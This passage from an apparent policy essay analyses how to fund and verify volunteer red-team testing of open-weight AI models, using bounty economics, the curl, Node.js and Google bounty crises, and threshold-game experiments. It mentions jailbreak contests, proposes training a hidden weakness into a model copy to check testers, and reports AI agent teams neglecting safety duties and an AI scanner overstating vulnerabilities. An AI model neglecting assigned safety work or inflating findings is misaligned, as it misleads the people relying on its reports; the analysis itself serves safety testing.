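To solve this, the researchers gave the tool an extra reward for a successful attack of a kind it hadn't found before. A bounty for human testers could likewise pay in full for the first finding of each kind and very little for the rest. Somebody would have to decide which findings are of the same kind, and testers would probably argue about those decisions.

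### Paying for a test that finds nothing

A bonus for new kinds of flaw still pays testers nothing for checking an area where the model has no flaws. To meet a required minimum of coverage, that area needs a documented null result, which is a report that someone tested it properly and found no flaw. Funders who pay for null results have to specify what counts as a proper test, or they will get reports of superficial ones.

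The number of attempts is a sensible place to start. If a model fails on 0.5% of attempts, like the strongest one in Dziemian's contest, a hundred independent attempts have a 61% chance of finding no failures. It takes about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For a model that fails on 8.5% of attempts, 34 are enough. Fifty attempts without a failure are therefore fairly good evidence against a large weakness but almost no evidence against a small one.

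At one minute each, 600 attempts take ten hours, which costs $1,000 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. People do seem willing to make about that many, since the average participant in that contest made nearly 590 attempts, for an average of $86 in prizes. But they spread those attempts over 13 models and 41 scenarios. Treating the attempts as independent is also generous, because repeating one idea 600 times tests only that idea. The specification should therefore ask for a range of approaches as well as a set number of attempts.

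The OLMo event had most of what such reports need. Its software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't present only the cases that suited their argument. A similar log would let a funder see what a tester tried before finding nothing. The log should also identify the exact weights tested, since weights can change between preview and release, as Mistral's did.

McGregor and colleagues suggest publishing successful reports, and perhaps unsuccessful ones, so that newcomers can see what judges want and judges receive fewer duplicates. Gray Swan banned participants from sharing successes until thirty days after its 2025 contest, which makes sense when people are competing for prizes. Open-weight models call for further caution because nobody can patch the copies already in circulation. But a public list of areas, attempts and model versions would be enough to direct the next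 volunteer to an untested area, without explaining how any successful attack worked.

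## False claims on the pool

Anyone who pays for tests that find nothing can expect some reports of tests that never happened. Chen and colleagues' model leaves out such reports because it assumes that everyone who takes a share of the pool has paid the cost *c* of testing. Suppose that, instead of testing or doing nothing, people can also file an empty report, which costs them *e*, far less than *c*, and passes the funder's checks with probability *q*. The results below are a new approximation, not a published finding. They ignore chance variation in the number of claims and assume at first that honest reports always pass.

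### What honest testers have left

An empty report earns *q* times a share of the pool on average, so people gain by filing more of them as long as a share is worth more than *e*/*q*. Each one that passes makes the shares smaller, until a share is worth about *e*/*q* and filing more no longer pays. Honest testers get the same share as everyone else, so they can't get more than *e*/*q* either, however large the pool is.

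For the twenty users from earlier sections, a test costs $1,200. If an empty report takes $60 worth of time, *e* is 0.05*c*, and the ceiling depends on the checks as follows:

| Chance that an empty report passes | Most that a share can be worth | Best result for a lone honest tester |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $300 (0.25*c*) | −$900 |
| 10% | $600 (0.5*c*) | −$600 |
| 5% | $1,200 (1.0*c*) | 0 |
| 2% | $3,000 (2.5*c*) | +$1,800 |

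Testing pays for the first honest tester only if checkers catch more than 95% of empty reports. In general, *q* must be below *e*/*c*.

With honest claimants, a $1,680 pool was enough to get the twenty users out of the no-volunteer trap. If one in ten empty reports passes, a lone tester gets about $600 from that pool and still loses $600. The state with no volunteers is then stable again, and the tipping point is about 8%, only a little better than the 11% without a pool. Raising the pool to $100,000 would leave the tipping point at 8%, because the extra money would only attract more empty reports.

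If seven of the twenty are already testing, the $1,680 pool pays them $240 each. An empty report then earns $24 on average, which is less than it costs to file, so nobody files one. False claims therefore do the most damage in communities with no testers, which the pool was meant to help.

False claims also create work for whoever checks them. When nobody tests, people file empty reports until the combined cost of faking them is about equal to the pool. At about $60 per report, that means 28 reports for a $1,680 pool and 167 for a $10,000 pool. If a report costs more to check than to fake, checking them all costs more than the pool, whatever its size.

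Stricter checks help only if they reject false reports without rejecting too many honest ones. Suppose a funder lowers *q* to 4% but also rejects 30% of honest reports. A share can now be worth $1,500, but an honest tester has only a 70% chance of getting one. The tester's expected payment is therefore $1,050, which is still less than the cost of the test.

### What AI tools do to both costs

AI tools make both real tests and empty reports cheaper. If *e* fell from $60 to $6 while a test still cost $1,200, checkers would have to catch 99.5% of empty reports instead of 95%. If the cost of a test also fell tenfold, 95% would be enough again, but the $1,680 pool could attract 280 empty reports instead of 28.

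Checking reports is a problem even if every tester is honest. If a test costs $120 and testers have no personal stake, a $1,680 pool attracts about 14 of them, although the community needs only five. If each report takes $150 worth of time to check, checking all 14 costs $2,100.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the same change in software security. It divides the work of repairing a flaw into generating a candidate report, validating it, proving that the flaw matters, preparing a fix, and getting the project's maintainers to review and release the fix. Language models have made candidate reports easy to produce, so maintainers' time is now the scarce resource.

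At the quoted prices for Claude Opus 4.6, a run that reads 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) and writes 20,000 costs $1.50. Suppose each run produces one report, someone is paid $100 to spend an hour checking it, and 15% of the reports describe real vulnerabilities. Each confirmed vulnerability then costs about $677, with $10 for the model and $667 for the checking.

Open-source software projects have had to deal with false claims since 2025. Their code is public, volunteers do much of the maintenance, and outsiders report flaws in the hope of money or credit. A software flaw is usually easier to confirm than a claim that someone tested a model and found nothing, so false claims may well be a harder problem for model testing than for these projects.

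### The Internet Bug Bounty

The Internet Bug Bounty was a pool for open-source software, funded by donors including large software companies and run by HackerOne, which hosts bug bounties. It paid a reward for each flaw instead of splitting a fixed sum among all participants, so it resembles Chen and colleagues' pool only in its donor funding. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* puts the HackerOne pool's total awards at over $1.5 million.

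According to the policy history published by HackerOne (2026), the person who found a flaw got 80% of the reward and the open-source project got 20%, because fixing flaws was often thankless work for overworked volunteers. The programme paid only after the maintainers had confirmed the flaw, fixed it and published an advisory. If several people reported the same flaw, only the first could be paid.

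These rules brought *q* close to zero, since an invented flaw would have to go undetected through a repair and a public announcement. But the pool left the checking to the projects, so a bad report still took up a volunteer's evening even though it cost the donors nothing.

Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, had been in the scheme since 2016. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports the project, counted over 30 invalid reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026 and called the burden on volunteers unsustainable. The approximation above predicts hardly any invalid reports under such strict payment rules. Perhaps filing took almost no effort, or the reporters believed their AI tools' output. Someone who sincerely believes a false finding will send it in even with almost no chance of payment.

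HackerOne stopped accepting new submissions to the pool on 27 March 2026. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* attributes the pause to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports, but HackerOne wrote that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster and more widely, and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". The problem HackerOne described was too many real flaws, which better fraud detection would not have solved.

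The pause also ended the Node.js bounty. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explained that the project had no budget of its own for rewards and would keep accepting reports without paying for them. Node.js still had many vulnerabilities to fix. An OpenJS Foundation (2026) update for the second quarter lists a Node.js security release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a release process cut from 36 steps to 7, and a new AI-assisted tool for sorting reports. A single pool can fund bounties for many projects that couldn't pay for their own, but they all lose their rewards at once if the pool stops.

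### curl before and after its bounty

curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. It ended its own bounty at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports the project's conclusion that the prospect of a reward had tempted people to invent flaws, which overloaded the maintainers.

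The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for hosting code. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, soon called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026). Curl returned to HackerOne in March, without a bounty.

The invented reports then stopped, but the total number of reports rose. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were recently arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. About 15–16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood of AI-written reports. Many others described ordinary bugs.

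On 14 May curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's mailing-list message of 18 May 2026. Later that month he wrote in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) that he spent almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had, for the first time, raised concerns about his working hours. For each report he had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find when the flaw first appeared, write an advisory, and correspond with the reporter and the rest of the team.

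curl took no vulnerability reports at all in July. In a post on the same page as *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg described the effect on the maintainers as almost immediate relief, and knew of no attack that had resulted. Reports resumed in August. In September a researcher at the AI company Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. curl's security team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

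In November a free scanning service from Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers judged only five to be vulnerabilities, while 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. So 41 of the 45 claims pointed to something that needed fixing. By then curl had confirmed more than 80 vulnerabilities in 2026, and Stenberg wrote that invented reports had been practically gone since the spring.

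The end of curl's bounty may not be why the invented reports stopped. That explanation would fit the approximation, since an empty report can't earn anything without a bounty. But AI tools were improving over the same months, and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, which can't all have just ended a bounty, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. curl does show that a project can keep receiving many good reports without paying for them. The next sections discuss why people send them.

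### Google's pause

Google's bounty for its own open-source software pays between $100 and $31,337 per report. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that in March the company began requiring stronger proof, because many AI-generated reports described bugs with little effect on security or flaws that could not be triggered in the way claimed.

That wasn't enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the products themselves. It said this was because of a big rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The rest of the programme, including rewards for flaws in the software supply chain, stayed open (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google promised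 an update in early 2027 and pointed researchers to a separate scheme that pays for security improvements to its code.

Invalid reports were still overwhelming a large, paid programme half a year after they had almost disappeared from an unpaid one. This makes it more plausible that money attracts invalid reports, but the comparison is weak because the programmes differ in many other ways.

| Programme | What overwhelmed it | Response |
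|---|---|---|
| curl, 2025 to January 2026 | Invented or worthless reports | Ended its bounty |
| Node.js, winter 2025–26 | Invalid reports | Required a good record from reporters |
| Internet Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Real flaws, found faster than projects could fix them | Stopped taking submissions |
| curl, since March 2026 | Real flaws and ordinary bugs | Took a month off, then handled minor flaws in public |
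| Google's open-source bounty, October 2026 | Mostly invalid automated reports | Stopped taking product reports |

In a bounty for model testing, false reports threaten the required minimum more than a large number of valid reports does, because a funder who believes them will count tests that nobody did. Valid reports show that the testing has happened, perhaps several times over. But somebody still has to read them, and once a model's weights are in circulation, the developer can only warn users and fix the next version.

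### Shutting out people without a record

Node.js responded to invalid reports by requiring a minimum Signal, HackerOne's score for the quality of a researcher's past reports. From 19 February, researchers without a score could no longer report through HackerOne and had to contact the project on a chat channel (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). GitHub (2026) introduced a similar requirement for its public bounty, which pays $250 to $10,000 per flaw, and kept higher rewards for a VIP programme that recruits researchers from the public one.

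A gate like this saves the checkers a lot of reading, but it can turn away good testers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models this trade-off for software companies. In the model, outside researchers race attackers to find the same severe flaws. Rules against spam make taking part more burdensome for researchers but not for attackers, who never use the platform. Fewer researchers take part, so attackers more often find a flaw first, but the company has fewer reports to process.

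In the paper's main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reports cost nothing to process, the company's total cost rises from 13.1 to 14.3 units. If processing is expensive, the cost falls, in one case from 20.5 to 17.2. Companies with the most to lose from an attack are the most likely to be worse off. The platform may not notice, because each remaining researcher has less competition and wins more often.

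These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out the main benefit of the rules because it contains no worthless reports, as Oyama and colleagues acknowledge. They also give a test that a company could apply to its own records. The rules have certainly helped if the money they saved exceeds the number of valid severe reports lost multiplied by the damage one such flaw could do. If a gate saves $5,000 and loses two valid severe reports, it passes only if one such flaw could do less than $2,500 in damage.

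Gates look better in the threshold game. Smaller groups are more likely to reach a fixed minimum, so shutting out half the community need not hurt, but it does if the people shut out have low costs or rare skills. A biologist who has never reported a software flaw has no Signal, but may be the only person able to test a model for help with pathogens. The lawyer who did best on Gray Swan's original site might not have passed a gate either.

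### Deposits, limits and proof

Deposits discourage false claims without costing honest testers much. Cantina, a bounty platform described by Oyama and colleagues, requires researchers to put down a deposit with each report. It keeps the deposit if the report is spam and refunds it if the researcher made an honest mistake.

In the approximation, a deposit of *D* raises the ceiling on a share from *e*/*q* to (*e* + (1−*q*)*D*)/*q*. If an empty report costs $60 (*e*) and one in ten passes (*q* = 0.1), a deposit of $67 raises the ceiling from $600 to about $1,200, the full cost of a test, and a deposit of $100 raises it to $1,500. A form that took everyone $67 worth of time would have about the same effect, but honest testers wouldn't get that time back.

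Deposits work less well if testers don't trust the checkers to be fair, and Oyama and colleagues note that deposits are harder on people without ordinary bank accounts. Deposits also do little to deter reporters who sincerely believe a false finding, at least until those reporters have lost a deposit or two.

Limits on entries are simple to run. Immunefi, another platform, allows new researchers one report every 24 hours until they earn their first payment, but people can easily get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. A closed list of five places, as in the section on pledges, is tighter because the funder never has more than five reports to check at a time. It still needs deposits or some other screening, because someone who never intends to test can take a place from someone who would.

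Demands for proof both raise *e* and lower *q*, but they can be excessive. Oyama and colleagues cite a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and got no reward because the reviewers wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. Model testing has a similar problem with the most dangerous subjects, because the most convincing proof that a model helps with bioweapons is the harmful answer itself, which a funder shouldn't ask strangers to send.

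For other subjects, claims are easier to prove with open-weight models than with closed ones. If a tester's log of the kind described in the previous section also records the settings, a checker can rerun a sample of its entries on another machine. If a tenth of the entries are invented, rerunning 30 at random has a 96% chance of catching at least one. Answers can differ slightly between machines even with the same settings, so checkers have to allow for this.

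A log proves that someone ran the prompts, but not that the prompts were good. An AI tool could reword one weak attack 600 times and produce a genuine log. A funder could test for effort by planting flaws, as *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes for software bounties. For example, the funder could train a hidden weakness into a copy of the model and see which testers report it. The copy would have to stay on the funder's server, because anyone with both sets of weights could compare them and detect the change. If careful testers missed the planted flaw one time in ten, a share would have to be worth about $1,330 to make an honest test worthwhile.

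### Who checks the reports

Under any of these remedies, people still have to read some reports. CoClaw's *The bounty ended. The queue was the story* cites Stenberg's July 2025 estimate that each report to curl occupied three or four people for thirty minutes to three hours. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours, or $150 to $1,200 at $100 an hour. At the upper end, checking one report costs as much as a whole test in the twenty-user example. Judging at the OLMo event was similarly laborious.

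A funder could pay checkers from the pool, much as the Internet Bug Bounty gave 20% of each reward to the project. With a $10,000 pool, 20% would pay for 13 quick checks or one thorough one. The remaining $8,000 could attract up to 133 empty reports at $60 each. A fixed share for checkers could therefore be enough only if the funder first reduced the number of reports with deposits or a closed list.

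Random inspection is cheaper but needs much larger penalties. Suppose the funder checks one report in five, catches 90% of the empty ones it checks, and pays everyone else. An empty report then has an 82% chance of earning a share. If a share is worth $1,200, the deposit would have to be over $5,100 to make filing an empty report unprofitable. Few volunteers would risk that much on a stranger's judgement.

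The claimants could also check each other. If three honest testers and three false claimants split $10,000, each gets $1,667. Exposing one false claim raises every remaining share to $2,000, so an honest tester gains $333 from a check that might cost $150. The other honest testers gain as much without doing anything, so each would prefer that someone else did the checking. Getting an honest report thrown out would also raise each remaining share by $333, so the funder couldn't accept a rival's verdict without verifying it.

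Better AI tools might reduce the cost of checking as well, and both Node.js and HackerOne already use AI to sort reports. But Anthropic's scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, and the maintainers agreed with only five. Stenberg wrote that AI tools are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, though they now often supply working demonstrations, which used to be a difficult part of a reporter's job. AI may therefore be able to confirm that a model gave a certain answer before it can judge whether the answer matters or whether the testing was thorough.

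Users have been slow to pay for this work. In May Stenberg asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project could hire more developers. No new company signed up in July, even though only paying customers could count on support with security problems that month. Stenberg took this as a sign that commercial users weren't worried, but it could also mean that each company preferred to let others pay. Some large companies have funded open-source security more generally. According to daily.dev, Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and OpenAI provided $12.5 million to help maintainers deal with AI-generated reports.

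Since 26 October curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess them. Stenberg concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time, but he hopes that more people will share the work. Public logs would let users of an open-weight model share the checking in the same way. But each user would benefit from a careful check even if someone else did it, so the community would have a second volunteer's dilemma on top of the one the bounty was supposed to solve. With a closed list of five testers, paying someone to check the reports would cost between $750 and $6,000 at curl's rates.

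## How people behave in threshold games

The results for the twenty users assume that people volunteer more when they gain from it and less when they don't. Experimenters have had real people play games with the same structure, though usually with much less money at stake than in a $1,200 test.

### Raising the number needed

Mago and Pate (2023), in *Greed and fear*, compared groups that needed one volunteer with groups that needed two. When two were needed, each person was more likely to volunteer, but the group was less likely to succeed. Similarly, in the better of the model's stable states for the twenty users, requiring five testers instead of one raises the share who volunteer from 11% to 34% but lowers the chance of success from 91% to 87%.

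In *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, Bolle and Spiller (2016) tested every threshold from one to four in groups of four. A contribution cost 40% of what the player would gain if the group succeeded. Eighty people played eight rounds at each threshold, with new partners every round.

| Contributors needed | Share who contribute, in theory | Share who did | Chance of success, in theory | Chance of success at the observed rate |
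|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 26% | 36% | 71% | 83% |
| 2 of 4 | 46% | 53% | 63% | 72% |
| 3 of 4 | 78% | 62% | 79% | 51% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 78% | 100% | 36% |

Where there are two stable states, the theoretical shares are for the better one. The paper prints 76% for a threshold of three, but its formula gives 78%. The chances of success are new calculations that assume players decide independently.

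People contributed more than the theory predicts when the group needed one or two contributors, and less when it needed three or four. Groups that needed all four members still averaged 3.1 contributors, compared with 1.4 in groups that needed only one. If partial testing is useful, a funder might get more of it by announcing a higher minimum, even though the community would miss that minimum more often. This would be a bad idea under a pledge list, where nobody tests if the group falls just short.

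The groups mostly avoided the equilibrium in which everyone refuses, which exists at thresholds of two, three and four. Over half the players contributed at each of these thresholds. According to the formula, the tipping points are 22%, 54% and 74%, so average participation was above the tipping point at each threshold, but only slightly when all four players had to contribute. In sessions that played the threshold of four in the second half, 90% contributed, which implies about 65% in sessions that played it earlier. Experience with the easier thresholds may have helped. Eight rounds may also have been too few for volunteering to die out.

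Other groups did worse. Bolle and Spiller note that most earlier experiments in which everyone had to contribute favoured the safe choice of staying out. In one of these, by Feltovich and colleagues, only 37% to 45% contributed when players couldn't communicate. In Cadsby and Maynes's all-or-nothing games without refunds, groups of ten that needed five contributors succeeded in 6% of rounds. The model correctly predicts that these groups would fail, because the lowest cost ratio in those games was 0.33 and the highest that such a group can sustain in theory is 0.26.

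Bolle and Spiller also fitted a statistical model to the second half of their sessions, including a mirror-image version of the game with another eighty people. In this model, about half the players followed the better equilibrium and about one in six contributed almost every time. Players behaved as if contributing cost about a quarter less than it really did, which Bolle and Spiller attribute to a "warm glow" from helping. For the fifty users in the first section, a discount of that size would lower the cost ratio from 0.25 to about 0.18, below their limit of 0.204, and volunteering could then survive without a bounty. But a contribution in this experiment cost 16 or 32 euro cents, and few people would value the warm glow from a $3,000 test at $750.

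### Greed, fear and competition

People might refuse to volunteer because they hope to free-ride on someone else's work, or because they fear that too few others will join and their own effort will be wasted. Mago and Pate found signs that both motives affected volunteering. In a game that needed one volunteer, the psychologists Ullrich and Krueger found that making free-riding more profitable reduced willingness to volunteer more than making joint failure less painful did. A funder might therefore achieve more by making free-riding less attractive, for example by giving testers early access to the results, than by warning users about the dangers of an untested model.

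Mago and Pate also primed some players before the game with cues meant to bring out a competitive or a charitable identity. The competitive cues increased volunteering when two volunteers were needed, but neither kind of cue made a difference when one was enough. However, Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, found that thresholds without any competition raised cooperation as much as competitions between groups did. A clearly stated minimum may therefore be enough, without the judging that contests require.

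### Do larger groups do worse?

When one volunteer is enough, theory predicts that people in larger groups will volunteer less often and that larger groups will more often end up without a volunteer. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found in the laboratory that people did volunteer less often in larger groups, but that larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often. Ginzburg reports that experiments typically find the drop in individual volunteering but not the predicted drop in the group's chance of success.

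Goeree and colleagues explain the discrepancy by adding noise to the theory, so that people usually make the more profitable choice but sometimes don't. They also found that some people volunteered much more readily than others. In a big group, at least one person is likely to volunteer even if each person rarely does. If each of 100 people has a 3% chance of volunteering whatever the incentives, the chance of at least one volunteer is 95%.

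Noise helps less when the group needs five testers. The same 100 people would produce five volunteers only 18% of the time, and it would take about 300 people to get back to 95%. But those few volunteers can make testing worthwhile for others. With five testers needed and a cost ratio of 0.1, the tipping point in a group of 100 is 2.1%. A community where 3% volunteer is already past it, so volunteering could grow to nearly 7% without a bounty. This growth depends on the low cost ratio, since at 0.25 a group of 100 has no tipping point.

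Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, found no effect of team size on willingness to volunteer. They advertised an ordinary job on a German online labour market, where workers rated 30 forum comments for hate speech and earned €0.90. Afterwards, the workers learned that their team needed one volunteer to rate 30 more. If anyone agreed, everyone on the team would get another €0.90. The experimenters told each worker, at random, that the team had 3, 30 or 300 members.

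Between 51% and 55% volunteered, with no statistically significant difference between team sizes. As a rough guide, if doing the work felt as bad as losing half the bonus, Diekmann's formula would predict that 29% would volunteer in a team of three and 0.2% in a team of 300. In the largest team, over 150 people were willing to do a job that needed only one person. A second experiment with 2,733 participants found almost the same rates.

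The workers had not simply missed the point. About 93% could recall their team's size, and they responded to money:

| Who gets the second €0.90 | Share willing to continue |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 27% |
| The whole team, if anyone volunteers | 53% |
| Only the worker who continues | 68% |

Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that group size didn't matter because the ratings went into real research on hate speech, which gave the work a purpose. They tested this with another 338 people in teams of 3 and 30. When the instructions stressed that the work was useful, 73% volunteered in the small teams and 64% in the large ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When workers learned that nobody would use the ratings, the gap was significant, at 72% and 55%. But with about 85 people in each of the four conditions, the experiment is too small to show that a drop of 17 points really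 differs from a drop of 9, so it is only weak evidence that purpose explains the result.

For a large open community, the laboratory results suggest that each member will do less but somebody will probably contribute. The online result suggests higher turnout but more wasted effort. If half of a hundred users tested a model at $1,200 each, they would spend about $60,000 on work that needed $6,000, and a $1,680 pool would pay each of them about $34. People are unlikely to volunteer at that rate for a test that takes days, whereas the extra ratings took workers about a quarter of an hour.

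Related experiments also give some reason not to worry that a large group will contribute too little. In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams tested groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 in which people could choose to pay towards a shared benefit. Their results contradicted the common view that larger groups are worse at providing such benefits.

### People who want to be the one

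Large groups get the job done partly because some people prefer to do it themselves. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, designed an experiment to count these people. Everyone in a group received $10 except one unlucky member. Any of the others could give up a small sum, which would leave both the donor and the unlucky member with $10 minus that sum. Only the first volunteer paid. People had 30 seconds and could choose to volunteer at the first possible instant, at the last, in between, or not at all.

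Someone who only wants the unlucky person to get help should wait until the last moment and hope that somebody else pays. Bergstrom and colleagues therefore classified people who volunteered immediately as wanting to be the one who helps. They also measured how many people refused even when nobody else could help.

| Cost of helping | Did others learn who paid? | Want to be the one | Refuse even if nobody else can help |
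|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | No | 22% | 21% |
| $1 | Yes | 36% | 17% |
| $4 | No | 15% | 40% |
| $4 | Yes | 19% | 42% |

Recognition seems to have helped when helping was cheap. At $4 the rise from 15% to 19% is well within the margin of error.

Even a 15% share of eager helpers would push the twenty users past their tipping point of 11%. In a community of 100, it would produce five testers almost every time. But the share of eager helpers fell as the cost rose from $1 to $4, and nobody knows how many would remain at $1,200. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that eager helpers can overcome free-riding unless a group needs widespread participation, which is another reason to set the minimum as a fixed number of testers rather than a share of users.

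Whether and when people volunteered in the experiment was related to whether they had given blood or joined a bone marrow registry, but not to their gender. An organiser looking for eager testers could therefore start with people who have already done unpaid work for similar projects.

### What people expect of each other

In the volunteer's dilemma, anyone who is sure that someone else will do the job should stay out. Hillenbrand and colleagues asked workers how likely it was that at least one teammate would volunteer. But workers who gave higher estimates were more likely to volunteer themselves, by about five percentage points for each additional ten points in their estimate.

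People may want to do what they believe most others do, or may not want to look lazy. If so, an organiser should publicise how many testers have already signed up, even though in theory this could persuade others that they aren't needed. But the experimenters didn't control what people believed about others. People who had already decided to volunteer may have assumed that others were like them, in which case publishing the number would have no effect.

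Bolle and Spiller found behavior closer to the theory. A player whose decision had been decisive in one round was more likely to contribute in the next, with odds about 2.4 times as high, which would raise an even chance of contributing to about 71%. Players had new partners each round, so having been decisive once didn't make them decisive again. The paper also cites three experiments in which players chose one after another, and those who knew the group couldn't succeed without them contributed more often.

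Both findings support a public list that shows how many places remain. A visitor who sees "four of five places filled" knows that others are taking part and that one more person would complete the group. A count of one out of five is much less encouraging on both points, so the early bonuses and commissioned tests described in the section on pledges would be most useful at that stage.

### Naming the people responsible

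Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, let small groups talk before deciding who would contribute. Each person could give a fixed amount of money, and everyone benefited if enough people gave. The groups worked out exactly how many contributors they needed and chose who they would be. Every group that did this got the shared benefit, with almost no wasted contributions. Groups that faced the same problem but couldn't talk did worse.

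This is the equilibrium described in the section on the trap, where five named users test and the other fifteen don't. The experiment shows that people can find this arrangement themselves and stick to it, at least when they can talk as a group and the contribution is a single payment. A week of testing leaves more time for someone to drop out, so an organiser would still need a reserve.

Naming one person to do a job can also help when no one feels responsible for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Software from teams of nine agents generally caught fewer cases than software from a single agent. Naming one agent as safety lead raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points, about enough to close the gap, though the effect varied between models. Telling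 every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help. The agents had nothing to gain by shirking, so the study is more about neglected duties than free-riding. Still, its results are a reason to avoid a community rule that makes all users equally responsible for testing.

### When some can test more cheaply

When costs differ and everyone knows them, the person with the higher cost may, strangely, volunteer more often in theory. Suppose one test is enough, a specialist can do it for $1,200 and a generalist for $6,000, and each loses $12,000 if neither does it. In the equilibrium where both randomize, the specialist volunteers half the time and the generalist 90% of the time.

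The specialist would rather pay $1,200 than take even a modest risk of losing $12,000, so will leave the decision to chance only if the generalist is very likely to test. The generalist will leave it to chance only if the risk of the specialist not testing is as high as 50%. In the resulting equilibrium, the generalist does most of the testing despite being worse at it.

Bolle and Spiller report that people did not behave as predicted in a 1993 experiment by Diekmann. They also describe later experiments by Przepiorka and Diekmann in which one volunteer had to punish a wrongdoer. Those groups partly settled on the member who could do it most cheaply.

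Hillenbrand and colleagues point out that the prediction also reverses when people know only their own costs. Those with low costs then volunteer and those with high costs don't. This is closer to model testing, since few users know other people's testing costs. In their experiment, the time workers had needed for the first 30 comments made no difference to volunteering, but workers who found the work more unpleasant or pointless volunteered less. A worker who scored one standard deviation above average on this measure had about a 44% chance of volunteering, compared with 53% for the average worker. An open offer therefore seems likely to attract people who enjoy testing, but they may not be the fastest.

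A pooled bounty won't necessarily leave the work to the cheapest testers either. In Bolle and Spiller's groups, two of the four players had half the costs and half the gains of the other two. The group would have done best by relying on the two cheaper players first. In the statistical model, practically nobody followed that plan, and the two kinds of player contributed at similar rates except when all four were needed. This supports the model's use of the ratio *c/a* instead of the cost alone. It also means that a funder who wants the cheapest competent testers has to pick them or get them to identify themselves.

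Taking turns might help groups whose members differ in ability. Bolle and Spiller cite an experiment by Goren and colleagues in which five players' contributions were worth different amounts, from 5 to 25 points, and the group needed 30. Groups that chose one member at a time did better than groups that chose all at once. A public sign-up list could similarly let a tester with rare skills see what was missing before joining.

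### The experiment that is missing

No known experiment has split a fixed reward among the volunteers in a threshold game. Chen and colleagues' central prediction, that a large enough shared pool removes the trap, is therefore untested on people.

The nearest case is Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, which studies a game where one volunteer is enough and all volunteers split the cost equally. This may sound like splitting a reward, but the incentives go in opposite directions. Using the $1,200 test and the $1,680 pool, and leaving aside the benefit of the test itself, each volunteer gets:

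| Number of volunteers | Shared cost | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$1,200 | +$480 |
| 2 | −$600 | −$360 |
| 5 | −$240 | −$864 |

Volunteers gain from company under cost sharing and lose from it under a pool, so results from one can't stand in for the other.

Researchers could easily test this directly with groups of ten that need five contributors, at a cost ratio of 0.2. The groups would play without a reward until some groups stopped contributing, and the researchers would then add a pool. According to Chen and colleagues' formula, a pool of 1*c* should leave those groups at zero, while a pool of 2*c* should raise participation to about 63% and the chance of success to about 88%. The experiment should also record how fast participation rises, because the noise that Goeree and colleagues found suggests that people often don't respond to small advantages.

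An experiment could also check whether people dislike seeing their share of the bounty shrink. In the model, a tester can welcome a fifth tester who makes the project succeed, but someone who expected $1,680 and received $336 might not volunteer to test the next AI model.

### Small stakes and known numbers

Participants in the experiments by Bolle and Spiller, Hillenbrand and colleagues, and Bergstrom and colleagues had to give up at most about $4 or the time for a short online task. A $1,200 test is hundreds of times as expensive. People may decide more carefully when that much money is involved, so they would behave more as the theory predicts and over-volunteer less than the online workers did. The threshold experiments also used people with no special skills, whereas a community might have only a handful of members who can test whether a model gives help with pathogens.

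The players also knew how many people were in their group. Users who download a model from a public website don't know the size of theirs, but that probably matters little if the required number of testers is fixed.

Not knowing the threshold is more serious. Suppose the twenty users believe that the number of testers needed is equally likely to be anywhere from three to seven. A tester's highest possible chance of being decisive is then lower than before, so the highest cost ratio at which volunteering can survive falls from 0.22 to about 0.17. A funder can avoid this loss by announcing a definite minimum.

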